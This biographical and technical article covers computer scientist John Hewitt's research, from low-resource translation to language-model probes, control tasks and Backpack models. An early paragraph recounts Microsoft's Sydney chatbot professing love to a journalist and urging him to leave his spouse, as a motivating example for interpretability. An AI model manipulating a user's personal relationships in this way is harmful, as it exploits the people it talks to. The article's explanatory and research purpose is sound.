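# John Hewitt: education, research and academic career

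## Education, posts and first research at Penn

John Hewitt is a computer scientist who studies how language models work internally. He is an assistant professor at Columbia University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. On his homepage, he describes his subject as the "safety, control, and efficacy of neural language systems". He earned his undergraduate degree at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) and his doctorate at Stanford. His earliest papers were about translation.

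A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. The network consists of many artificial neurons joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths start out random, and training changes them by tiny amounts, trillions of times, as the network tries to predict the next word of sentences from a vast body of text (Quanta Magazine, 2025). To do this, the network turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector. This vector, called the word's representation, often depends on the surrounding words too. Words with similar uses tend to have learned vectors that lie close together, whereas giving every word in the dictionary its own slot would make *house* and *home* as unlike as any other two words.

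Interpretability is research into what such a network has learned and how it produces its outputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) explains the need for it by comparing two faults. In the 1990s, some Intel Pentium processors gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Intel could trace the error to one component, and fixing that component corrected it. Decades later, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney professed its love for a New York Times journalist and encouraged him to leave his spouse. Microsoft could not trace this fault to one component. It could retrain much or all of the model, but with no guarantee that this would fix the fault or leave everything else intact.

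### Studies and posts

The entries up to 2022 are based on a CV that Hewitt wrote in about 2023. Later entries are based on his thesis, his homepage and Columbia's web pages.

| Dates | Institution | Position | Worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | University of Pennsylvania | BSE, computer and information science | |
| May 2015–May 2016 | Johns Hopkins University | Research assistant | David Yarowsky, Matt Post |
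| 2016–2018 | University of Pennsylvania | Research assistant | Chris Callison-Burch |
| May–September 2018 | Amazon AI | Applied scientist intern | Katrin Kirchhoff, Arshit Gupta |
| September 2018–2024 | Stanford University | PhD, computer science | Christopher Manning, Percy Liang (advisers) |
| September 2020–February 2021 | Google AI | Research intern | Vincent Zhao, Kelvin Guu |
| June–October 2022 | DeepMind | Research scientist intern | Aida Nematzadeh, Adhiguna Kuncoro |
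| By autumn 2025 to the present | Columbia University | Assistant professor | |
| Present | Google DeepMind | Visiting researcher | |

According to his thesis, Hewitt got a C+ in Rajiv Gandhi's introductory discrete mathematics course at Penn, but Gandhi still wrote him a letter of recommendation for a research programme. Ani Nenkova, who had supervised some informal research he did, wrote another. Yarowsky mentored him that summer, and Callison-Burch then took him into his lab for the rest of the degree.

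A Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, which his CV dates to 2020, supported him at Stanford. His thesis is dated August 2024 and lists Manning as primary adviser and Liang as co-adviser. He was still a PhD student in February of that year, according to NYU's notice for his talk, *Understanding Language Models through Discovery and by Design* (2024). Columbia University's *CS Welcomes Six New Faculty* announced his appointment without giving a start date. He was teaching there by autumn 2025, since the class directory's entry for natural language processing, *Fall 2025 Computer Science W4705 section 002* (2025), lists him as instructor.

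### Translating with little parallel text

When Hewitt began research in 2015, language models were used narrowly. Hewitt recalls that if a translation system produced several possible Tamil versions of an English phrase, the language model scored how likely each one was to be good Tamil. The models of the time did this by counting. To estimate how likely *pizza* is after *eat the*, they divided the number of times *eat the pizza* occurs in a large collection of text by the number of times *eat the* occurs. Such models were appealing because they needed only Tamil text, which is far more plentiful than Tamil sentences paired with English translations.

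The shortage of parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, motivated most of Hewitt's early work. Translation systems learned from large amounts of parallel text, but many languages have little or none, so the text a system has to translate will keep including words that weren't in its training data.

Inflection makes the shortage worse. A Finnish or Turkish word has many forms, and a small collection of text contains only some of them. In 2016 Hewitt, Post and Yarowsky presented a system that automatically builds phrase pairs from the inflected forms of foreign words and their grammatical analyses, drawing on hand-made resources such as Wiktionary. They added these pairs to systems that translate Finnish, Czech and Turkish into English. This raised scores on BLEU, a standard measure (out of 100) of overlap with human translations, by up to 2.58 points when parallel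 text was scarce and up to 1.65 points when there was somewhat more. They simulated the scarcity, so the figures estimate the gain for a language that truly has little data.

At Penn he moved to a more basic task, bilingual lexicon induction, or working out what single words mean without parallel text. The first result was *Learning Translations via Matrix Completion* (Wijaya, Callahan and colleagues, 2024), on which Hewitt was third author. The paper dates from a September 2017 conference in Copenhagen, which he attended with money from a Penn fund for undergraduate research; 2024 is the year of a later online posting.

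They treated the dictionary as a table with gaps. Each column is a foreign word, each row an English word, and a cell holds a 1 where a translation is already known. Online shops face much the same problem when they guess which products a customer will like, and the method comes from there. Every English word *e* gets a short vector $p_e$, every foreign word *f* a vector $q_f$, and the score of the pair is the product of the two:

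$$\hat{x}_{e,f} = p_e \cdot q_f$$

The difficulty is that a dictionary lists only correct translations. An empty cell may be a wrong translation or merely a missing one, so training the model to output 0 there would be a mistake. Wijaya and colleagues therefore trained it to rank. They repeatedly picked an English word *e*, a foreign word *f* known to match it and a foreign word *g* not known to match it, and adjusted the vectors to widen the gap between the two scores. In symbols, they maximised the sum of

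$$\ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{e,f} - \hat{x}_{e,g})$$

over such triples, minus a penalty on large values. Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The known cells came largely from Wikipedia. For example, the Indonesian page *Kulkas* links to an English page, which gives *fridge* directly. It also links to the Italian page *Frigorifero*, which a crowdsourced Italian dictionary connects to English. For words with no such links, or too few, the system used word vectors that the team had trained on each language's Wikipedia, with a small neural network to map the English vectors into the foreign language's space.

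The team tested 27 languages against the 100,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia, and counted a success when a correct translation was among the top ten candidates. On a standard test of 1,000 nouns per language, the full system scored 86.0% for Italian, 87.1% for Spanish and 87.2% for Dutch. The best earlier method, by Ivan Vulić and Anna Korhonen, scored 78.8%, 81.8% and 80.8%.

Most of that gain came from extra data. The older method had used no human-made dictionary, and when Wijaya and colleagues gave their ranking method the same starting pairs, the Italian score rose only from 78.8% to 79.4%. Adding crowdsourced dictionaries raised it to 81.3%. The last and largest increase, to 86.0%, came from adding the Wikipedia links and the neural mapping together. This fits their argument that the framework can combine many weak sources of evidence at once, but the headline comparison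 is little evidence of how well the ranking method itself works.

It also explains where the system did badly. Somali, with 0.9 million words of Wikipedia text and 3,000 known translations, did far worse than Spanish, with over 500 million and 11,000. Vietnamese did poorly despite a large Wikipedia, and the authors suspected this was because of their crude way of splitting its text into words. In one error, the model that used only direct Wikipedia links translated the Indonesian *kesadaran* (awareness) as *consciousness*, followed by *goddess*, *friendship*, *night* and *nation*, while the full system ranked *awareness* second.

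### Translating by comparing pictures

Hewitt, Ippolito and colleagues pointed out on a 2018 conference poster that many people post images on websites in their own language. These images may help translate words from languages with little text, since a photograph of a cat looks much the same whatever language its caption is in. Shane Bergsma and Benjamin Van Durme had proposed this method in 2011, using up to 500 concrete nouns in each of a few European languages. The Penn group wanted to know whether it would work for ordinary vocabulary and for languages with little text.

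That required a far bigger collection. A team member's 2017 page, *Massive Multilingual Corpus for Learning Translations From Images*, says that Brendan Callahan led the multi-year project and Callison-Burch supervised it. It put the collection at 35 million images and web pages, or 25 terabytes, before the final release. The full account is in *Learning Translations via Images with a Massively Multilingual Image Dataset*, on which Hewitt and Daphne Ippolito share first authorship. For up to 10,000 frequent words in each of 100 languages, and for their English translations, the team took up to 100 results from Google Image Search. Google might have been translating the queries into English, which would have spoiled the experiment, so the team discarded images from pages that showed no sign of the right language and kept about 42%.

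An image-recognition network then turned every picture into a vector of 4,096 numbers. To score an English word $w_e$ as a translation of a foreign word $w_f$, the program takes each picture $i_f$ of the foreign word, finds the most similar picture $i_e$ of the English word, and averages these best matches:

$$\text{AvgMax}(w_f, w_e) = \frac{1}{|w_f|}\sum_{i_f \in w_f}\ \max_{i_e \in w_e} \cos(i_f, i_e)$$

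In an invented example, suppose the Indonesian word *kucing* (cat) has three pictures, and their closest matches among the pictures for *cat* have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. *Cat* then scores 0.8. If the closest matches among the pictures for *chair* have similarities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, *chair* scores 0.3 and ranks well below *cat*. The same method fails for *konsep* (concept), whose correct translation ranked 3,465th in the real experiment. A concept has no particular appearance, so its Indonesian and English pictures are unlikely to match.

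On 500 concrete nouns in five European languages, the top-ranked candidate was correct 68% of the time, but this fell to 23% on a realistic vocabulary of about 8,500 words in the same languages. Across 12 well-resourced languages, a correct answer reached the top ten for 41% of nouns, 20% of adjectives, 10% of adverbs and 6% of verbs. The method was meant to help languages with little text, but it did worse on them, scoring 16% over all words, against 29% for the well-resourced group, and under 4% for Gujarati. Poorer image search may be part of the reason, since human judges found 85% of the English pictures to be good illustrations of their word, but only 60% of the Uzbek ones.

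To predict when pictures would help, Hewitt and colleagues trained a small network on about 39,000 English words that people had rated from abstract to concrete. Its only input was the average and spread of each word's image vectors. The network rated *satisfyingly* as concrete because the search results were full of food, and it misjudged *fishhook* because of clip art. Its ratings were still useful. On the quarter of foreign words it rated most concrete, top-ten accuracy rose to 47% for the well-resourced languages and 33% for the others.

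They then used pictures to correct the 2017 text system. A second small network reordered the candidate translations using the text score, the image score and the predicted concreteness. Across six languages, this raised the share of correct first choices by 1.3 percentage points for all words and by a little over 3 points for the most concrete tenth (both 3.12 and 3.21 appear in the paper). Adding pictures corrected the translation of the Bosnian *košarkaški* from *football* to *basketball*.

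Mareike Hartmann and Anders Søgaard had argued in 2017 that images help only with simple nouns, and had found no benefit from combining them with text. Hewitt and colleagues replied that accuracy falls gradually as words become more abstract, and that combining the two does work if the text system takes priority. The evidence supports both points, though 6% accuracy for verbs is close to Hartmann and Søgaard's claim. The improvement is also small, and it depended on a dictionary of about 8,700 entries per language, more than half of which were used for training. The combined system as it stands could not be used for a language without such a dictionary. The dataset, known as MMID, may be the more lasting contribution, and the project's page offers all of it free through Amazon's public datasets programme.

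### Other work before Stanford

A second 2018 paper, with Daniel Deutsch and Dan Roth, dealt only with English. Its model produced a derived word from a root and a description, such as *runner* from *run* and "someone who runs". One part of the model learned the change in spelling, another learned to map the root's word vector to the derived word's, and the model learned to choose between their answers. Hewitt also co-authored XNMT, a software toolkit for neural machine translation, with 12 others.

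Hewitt did little work on translation after that, and none of the five studies in his thesis is about it. His interest in many languages lasted longer. When Columbia University hired him, it described his long-term goals as building systems that can learn a wide range of human languages, and giving people ways to understand and control what those systems do.

An early sign of the second goal is his work on dialogue systems with Gupta and Kirchhoff, during an internship at Amazon in the summer of 2018. These systems have to recognise what a user wants and pick out details such as a date or a place. Most systems learned both tasks jointly. The three objected that this made a model less transparent, so they designed a framework that divides the joint task into modules. They used it to develop a new class of models, which cut errors in picking out details by over 30% on one standard dataset compared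 with the best earlier system. They also listed ease of interpretation among the models' merits. He started at Stanford that September.

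## Probes: testing what language models encode about grammar

At Stanford, Hewitt turned from translation to studying language models. Models such as ELMo and BERT had learned from ordinary English text without being taught grammar, and systems built on them did well at many language tasks. Researchers wanted to know whether the models had learned grammar anyway. They couldn't tell by looking, because the models represent each word as a vector of roughly a thousand numbers.

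A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of a word, such as its part of speech, from a language model's vectors. The language model stays fixed. If the probe predicts the property correctly in new sentences, that is some evidence that the vectors encode it. In his blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt contrasts this with observing a model's behaviour, for instance checking whether it rates *the keys are* as more likely than *the keys is*. Behavioural tests show what a model can do but not how it does it, while a probe tests a specific guess about how the model stores linguistic information.

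### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether language models' word representations encode whole parse trees. A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammar that links each word to the word it depends on. Hewitt's example is *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. It contains the string *the store was out of food*, but the chef is the one who has no food. In the tree, *chef* is one link from *was*, though the two are six words apart in the sentence. *Store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four links from it in the tree, through *to*, *ran* and *chef*.

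Anyone who knows the number of links between every pair of words can rebuild the tree, because words at distance 1 are neighbours. So Hewitt and Manning asked whether distances between vectors match distances in the tree. They didn't expect this of the whole vector, which has to hold much besides grammar. Their probe is a matrix *B* that picks out and reshapes part of the vector space, and it measures the squared distance between words *i* and *j* there:

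$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

Suppose a three-word sentence has a tree that links the first word to the second and the second to the third. The tree distance is 1 between linked words and 2 between the first and third. If the words' vectors are (0,0,5), (1,0,2) and (1,1,7), their squared distances are 10 (first to second), 26 (second to third) and 6 (first to third), so the first and third words are closest even though the tree doesn't link them directly. If *B* drops the third coordinate, the vectors become (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), and their squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, which match the tree.

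Squaring the distances lets them match those in a tree, because each link can have its own perpendicular direction. Without squaring, three words at distances of 1, 1 and 2 would have to lie on a straight line, and a word with three neighbours would not fit at all. Hewitt and Manning also found that squaring worked better in practice.

To find *B*, they minimised the gap between the two kinds of distance over a large set of sentences with known trees:

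$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_{T_\ell}(w_i, w_j) - \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \Big|$$

Here $d_{T_\ell}$ is the number of links between two words in sentence $\ell$, and $|s_\ell|$ is the sentence's length. Dividing by $|s_\ell|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have more pairs of words, from dominating. To build a tree for a new sentence, a program connects all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. A second probe predicts each word's depth in the tree from the length of its transformed vector, which identifies the root, the word at the top.

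They tested the probes on the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* sentences, for which correct trees exist.

| Source of the tree | Links recovered | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's input layer (no context) | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's input layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
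| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Almost half the links join adjacent words, so simply linking each word to the next scores 48.9%. The untrained network is a more useful comparison because it mixes information between words much as ELMo's first layer does, but with random weights. ELMo's first layer scores 17 points higher than the untrained network, which is the best evidence here that the trees come from what ELMo learned.

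The trees also take up few dimensions. Letting *B* keep more than 64 or 128 of the 1,024 dimensions in ELMo and BERT-large brought no further gain. The main figure has held up in later work. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020), by Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček, reports 82.29% for a structural probe at layer 15. But the original results date from 2019, and far larger models have since replaced the ones tested. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also shows that such averages hide differences between links. Structural probes do worse when the linked words are far apart or deep in the tree, while the predictability of the words hardly affects performance.

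In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) questioned the structural probe's design. They kept the matrix *B* and changed only the goal of training, which was now to give the correct tree the smallest total distance rather than to match every distance. Using a multilingual version of BERT, their probe recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, and 11.1 percentage points more in English. The structural probe did better in all nine languages on Hewitt and Manning's other measure, how well predicted distances rank all the pairs of words.

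Each method did best on the measure it was trained for, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge. They tentatively prefer counting links, the standard measure in parsing, and argue that anyone who proposes a new measure has to justify it. Hewitt and Manning were testing the stricter idea that the space encodes all the distances, and they expected a more complex probe to parse better, so the result doesn't refute them. It does mean that a probe's score partly reflects how researchers trained it.

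### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may predict grammar correctly in new sentences even if the language model doesn't encode grammar, because the probe also learns from thousands of labelled training examples. This weakens the usual argument that the model must encode grammar because the probe had only the model's vectors to go on. A vector usually reveals which word it stands for, so the probe could learn from the labels that *store* is a noun, even if the language model had never grouped nouns together. Hewitt's post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to label a camera's photographs, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

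Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. For part-of-speech tagging, they created a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the 45 tags and keeping it fixed. *Store* might always count as an adverb and *ran* always as a number. The language model cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The paper was runner-up for best paper at EMNLP-IJCNLP 2019, a major language-processing conference.

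They compared linear probes, which only take weighted sums of a vector's numbers, with small neural networks with a hidden layer. The control accuracies for layer 2 and the untrained network can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Vectors | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
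| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On layer 1, the hidden layer raised accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points and memorisation by 21.6 points, so the extra accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, while accuracy on the real tags stayed at 97.2%.

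Parse trees were harder. The probe had to identify the word that each word depends on, while the control task attached every word at random to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of only 6.6. (The paper's prose gives 16.7, which its table lists for the same probe with dropout.) A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). Hewitt and Liang accepted that the simplest probes may be unable to extract some information about trees, and that a more complex probe is sometimes worth using despite its lower selectivity. They did not test the structural probe.

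Control tasks also cast doubt on comparisons between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. This may be because words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, rather than because that layer represents parts of speech better. The selectivity figures are consistent with this explanation, since the second layer is 0.6 points lower in accuracy but 5.4 points higher in selectivity. Hewitt didn't claim to have proved it, and writes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that the result "merely reopens the question".

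### Information, effort and baselines

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the tag. They held that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, so there is no reason to limit a probe's complexity. They rejected the choice between saying that the model encodes the structure and saying that the probe learned it.

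Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control tasks themselves. In English, *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parts. Since people memorise a great deal when they learn a language, Pimentel and colleagues also saw no reason to penalise probes for memorising. The first two points are true, but they do little to weaken control tasks as a measure of memorising, since memorising is all a lookup table does. The third is a better argument against choosing a probe for its selectivity alone.

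BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so one could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors. Under Pimentel and colleagues' definition, the vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and the same would be true of a model that had learned nothing. They concluded that, under this definition, looking for syntax in the vectors is nonsensical. They conceded that BERT might make the information easier to extract, and urged others to define "easier" rigorously.

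Their experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, in 11 languages. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of them. It provided more information about the type of grammatical link between two words in all 11, but by 12% at most. Some of the estimated gains for part of speech were negative, which is impossible in theory and shows how hard the gain is to estimate. The comparison still suggests that part of speech is a poor test of what context adds, because the word alone usually determines it.

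*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily tags can be predicted from vectors by counting the bits needed to communicate the tags. Suppose Alice has the vectors and the correct tags, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe and whatever he needs to correct its predictions, but sending the probe takes bits too. A small probe is enough if the vectors are neatly organised by part of speech, while random tags need a large one.

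On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The message lengths were much further apart, at 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones. On the input layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still needed longer messages (267 kilobits against 163). Across ten probe designs on that layer, random tags had the higher accuracy in eight but never the shorter message. This gives message length an advantage over selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang had used to pick probe settings by hand.

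Voita and Titov also found that real tags took fewer bits to encode from ELMo's first layer than from its second (85 against 103), which supports the older view of the two layers. But random tags also took fewer bits from the first layer (470 against 612), so some of the difference could still be because each word's identity is easier to read from that layer.

Hewitt returned to this subject in *Conditional probing* (2021), written with Kawin Ethayarajh and both his advisers. The paper starts from a flaw in how researchers used baselines. They would probe a layer and a simple baseline, such as the input layer, then subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. Suppose a word's identity settles its tag for 90 words out of 100, and a layer encodes the tags of only the other ten. Ignoring lucky guesses, the layer scores 10 and the baseline 90. The difference of −80 suggests that the layer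 adds nothing, even though it encodes exactly the tags the baseline misses.

Conditional probing gives the first probe both the baseline and the layer, and the second probe the baseline alone. In the example the scores are 100 and 90, so the layer adds 10. In symbols, with *B* now standing for the baseline and φ(*X*) for the layer's vector, the measure is

$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

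where the zeros merely fill the space that the layer's vector would take up.

Applied to ELMo, the older method measured 0.20 bits of information about broad parts of speech beyond the input layer in the first layer, and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap but left the first layer ahead, so Hewitt and Liang's suspicion was about half right. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the deeper layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the input layer fades, while what the network adds from context lasts much longer. The new method did not change the results for names or sentiment.

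The same paper answers Pimentel and colleagues with an example. An encrypted document and its decrypted copy contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the copy is useful to a reader without the key. A language model may similarly make the information in a sentence easier to use. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measured only the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. This is a sensible answer, but it makes every result depend on the chosen family, and they deliberately declined to say which family is correct.

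### Whether models use what probes find

A probe can find grammar in a model without showing that the model uses it. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, including Manning, tested this connection in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). They trained the structural probe and two other syntax probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, then ran the models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. If probes reveal the grammar that models rely on, models with better probe scores should pass more often.

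Structural probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP results between models, which was not statistically significant, and one of the other probes accounted for none. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like *herself* with the word they refer back to, showed a significant link with any syntax probe. Agarwal and colleagues were wary even of that link, because a control probe they had designed to ignore grammar significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms.

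They also looked at single sentences in four difficult sets, checking whether the structural probe found the most important link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes agreed only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would agree. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose probe scores were clearly better on the pairs they got right.

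This is strong evidence against using a probe score to predict how well a model handles grammar, but weaker evidence that models ignore the trees. Thirty-two models is a small sample, and all of them could use their trees but differ in BLiMP scores for other reasons. To test whether models use the trees, researchers have to alter the encoded tree and see whether behaviour changes, which Agarwal and colleagues did not do. They cite a 2021 study by Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy that did something similar. It found that editing the information a probe had identified could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

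Researchers now use control tasks well beyond the study of grammar. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the internal state at each step of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained a linear probe to predict which states would lead to a correct answer. Its average score over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

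But early states work more often than late ones, so the probe might only have been detecting how far along the reasoning was. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted Hewitt and Liang's method, training control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 combinations of task and model, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, though by only 0.042 in the weakest case. Their labels also avoid part of the difficulty with parse trees, since each label records what happened when the researchers used that state.

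## Backpack models, later doctoral work and teaching

A probe can show what a language model encodes, but it doesn't provide a way to fix the model. Later in his doctorate, Hewitt tried to design a model, the Backpack, that would be easier to fix and that people could understand by design. In a talk at NYU in February 2024, he presented the Backpack as part of the same project as his structural probes, which he had used to discover what existing models had learned.

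*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) starts with the words *The CEO believes that*, which a language model tends to continue with *he*. Replacing *CEO* with *nurse* flips the preference to *she*, so the bias seems to come from the profession word. Ideally, a single correction to *CEO* would hold in every sentence. This is hard in a Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. A Transformer repeatedly mixes each word's vector with information from other words, so one change to *CEO* can have different effects in different sentences.

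### How a Backpack works

A Backpack has several fixed vectors for each word in its vocabulary, called sense vectors. Hewitt and his co-authors, John Thickstun, Manning and Liang, used 16 per word in their main models. A word's sense vectors are the same in every sentence. A Transformer reads the text so far, but it only sets the weight of each sense vector. The model multiplies the sense vectors of all the words so far by their weights and adds them up:

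$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense vector $\ell$ of the word at position *j*, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its nonnegative weight when the model predicts the word after position *i*. A fixed matrix *E* then turns the sum into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities.

The name "Backpack" refers to "bag of words" models, which ignore word order, and a backpack is a more orderly kind of bag. One bag-of-words model, a version of word2vec, averages the vectors of the surrounding words, with one vector per word. This makes it a Backpack with one sense vector per word and equal weights.

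The model only adds weighted sense vectors together, so each one contributes $\alpha_{\ell ij} E^\top C(x_j)_\ell$ to the scores, and context affects only the weight $\alpha_{\ell ij}$. Suppose one sense vector of *nurse*, at full weight, adds 2 to the score of *she* and nothing to the score of *he*. In a sentence where its weight is 0.5 it adds 1, and where its weight is 0.1 it adds 0.2. Halving the vector halves these contributions to 0.5 and 0.1. This edit can't favour *she* in one sentence and *he* in another, because no weight is negative, but it may do almost nothing where the weight is close to zero.

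Nobody assigns meanings to the sense vectors, so the researchers looked at which words each one makes most likely. For *science*, one sense vector favours *fiction* and *denial*, another *replication* and *citation*, and a third *settled*. These are different uses of the word rather than dictionary meanings. Vectors with the same number often have similar roles across words, probably because one small network generates all the sense vectors. Sense 12 generally favours related words, such as *quick* and *fast* for *quickly*, while sense 3 favours likely next words, such as *cutter* after *pizza*.

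### How well it predicts text

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks in three sizes and compared each with a Transformer the same size as the one inside the Backpack. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if 20 words were equally likely, so lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a word from distant context, and BLiMP is the grammar benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues later used to test probes.

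| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 40M | 31.5 | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| Transformer | 30M | 34.4 | 21.3% | 77.8% |
| Backpack | 100M | 23.5 | 31.6% | 76.2% |
| Transformer | 70M | 24.5 | 29.7% | 80.4% |
| Backpack | 170M | 20.1 | 37.5% | 76.3% |
| Transformer | 124M | 20.2 | 34.9% | 81.9% |

The largest Backpack matches the comparison Transformer on perplexity and beats it on LAMBADA, but it has 46 million more parameters and is clearly worse at grammar. As the models get larger, the Backpack's lead in perplexity shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.1, and its deficit on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, grows from 2.2 points to 5.6.

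Backpack models predict text much better when each word has several sense vectors. In shorter training runs of the middle-sized model, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense vector per word to 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing.

### Editing the sense vectors

The main test of control again used *he* and *she*. The researchers noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns carried the gender stereotype. They wrote prompts that each contained one profession, such as *My CEO said that*, and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun by that of the less likely one. The average of these ratios is the bias ratio, which would be 1 for an unbiased model.

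The Backpack's ratio was initially 4.34. Removing sense 10 from the profession word lowered it to 2.88, and learning how much to reduce that sense's weight for each profession lowered it to 2.16. Hewitt and colleagues report reductions of 44% and 65%, but those percentages are correct only for the ratio's excess over 1, which fell from 3.34 to 1.88 and 1.16 respectively. The ratio itself fell by 34% and 50%.

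The Transformer started at 7.02. Removing the difference between *he* and *she* from the profession word's vector lowered this only to 6.72, and adjusting how much was removed did not help. These results support the claim that a Backpack is easier to correct, though only for one kind of bias in simple prompts. The researchers had no strong hypothesis about why the Backpack was less biased to begin with.

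They also edited facts. After they replaced the *Apple* component of *MacBook*'s sense vectors with *HP*, the model wrote about the MacBook as if HP made it. Their only evidence for this was sample texts. In a larger test, they steered the model towards 17 topics by strengthening the relevant sense vectors. This controlled the topic at least as strongly as a much slower method for Transformers, but the unmodified Transformer produced better text than the Backpack.

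### Limits and later tests

The 170M model was the largest that Hewitt and colleagues could train, and they did not know whether Backpacks would match Transformers at larger sizes. Backpacks also take longer to train and need more computation. The researchers did not call them inherently interpretable, because they believe no architecture is. A sense vector affects the score of every word in the vocabulary, so a list of its top words gives only a partial view of it.

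Hewitt and his colleagues had tested Backpacks only in English, where a single word or word piece usually means something by itself. In Chinese, several characters often make up one word, and some characters only spell out the sound of a foreign name. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) found that a 134M-parameter Backpack came close to a 104M-parameter Transformer, with a perplexity of 9.18 against 8.87. Training was less stable, because poor batches of text could change the sense vectors drastically.

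All these comparisons gave the Backpack extra parameters. In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) compared models of equal size and found that the Backpack did clearly worse. At 350M parameters, the Transformer reached a perplexity of 18.02 and the Backpack 20.48. At about 70M, on a different dataset, the perplexities were 21.09 and 24.60. Most of that 3.51-point gap seems to come from depth, since the sense vectors take up parameters that a Transformer can use for more layers. Cutting the Transformer from 14 layers to the Backpack's eight raised its perplexity by 2.29 points.

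The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different concern, that adding fixed vectors may be too simple when senses interact in more complex ways. Skianis and colleagues tested this by adding a non-linear step after the sum. This step closed only about 18% of the gap, so the simple addition accounts for a small part of it.

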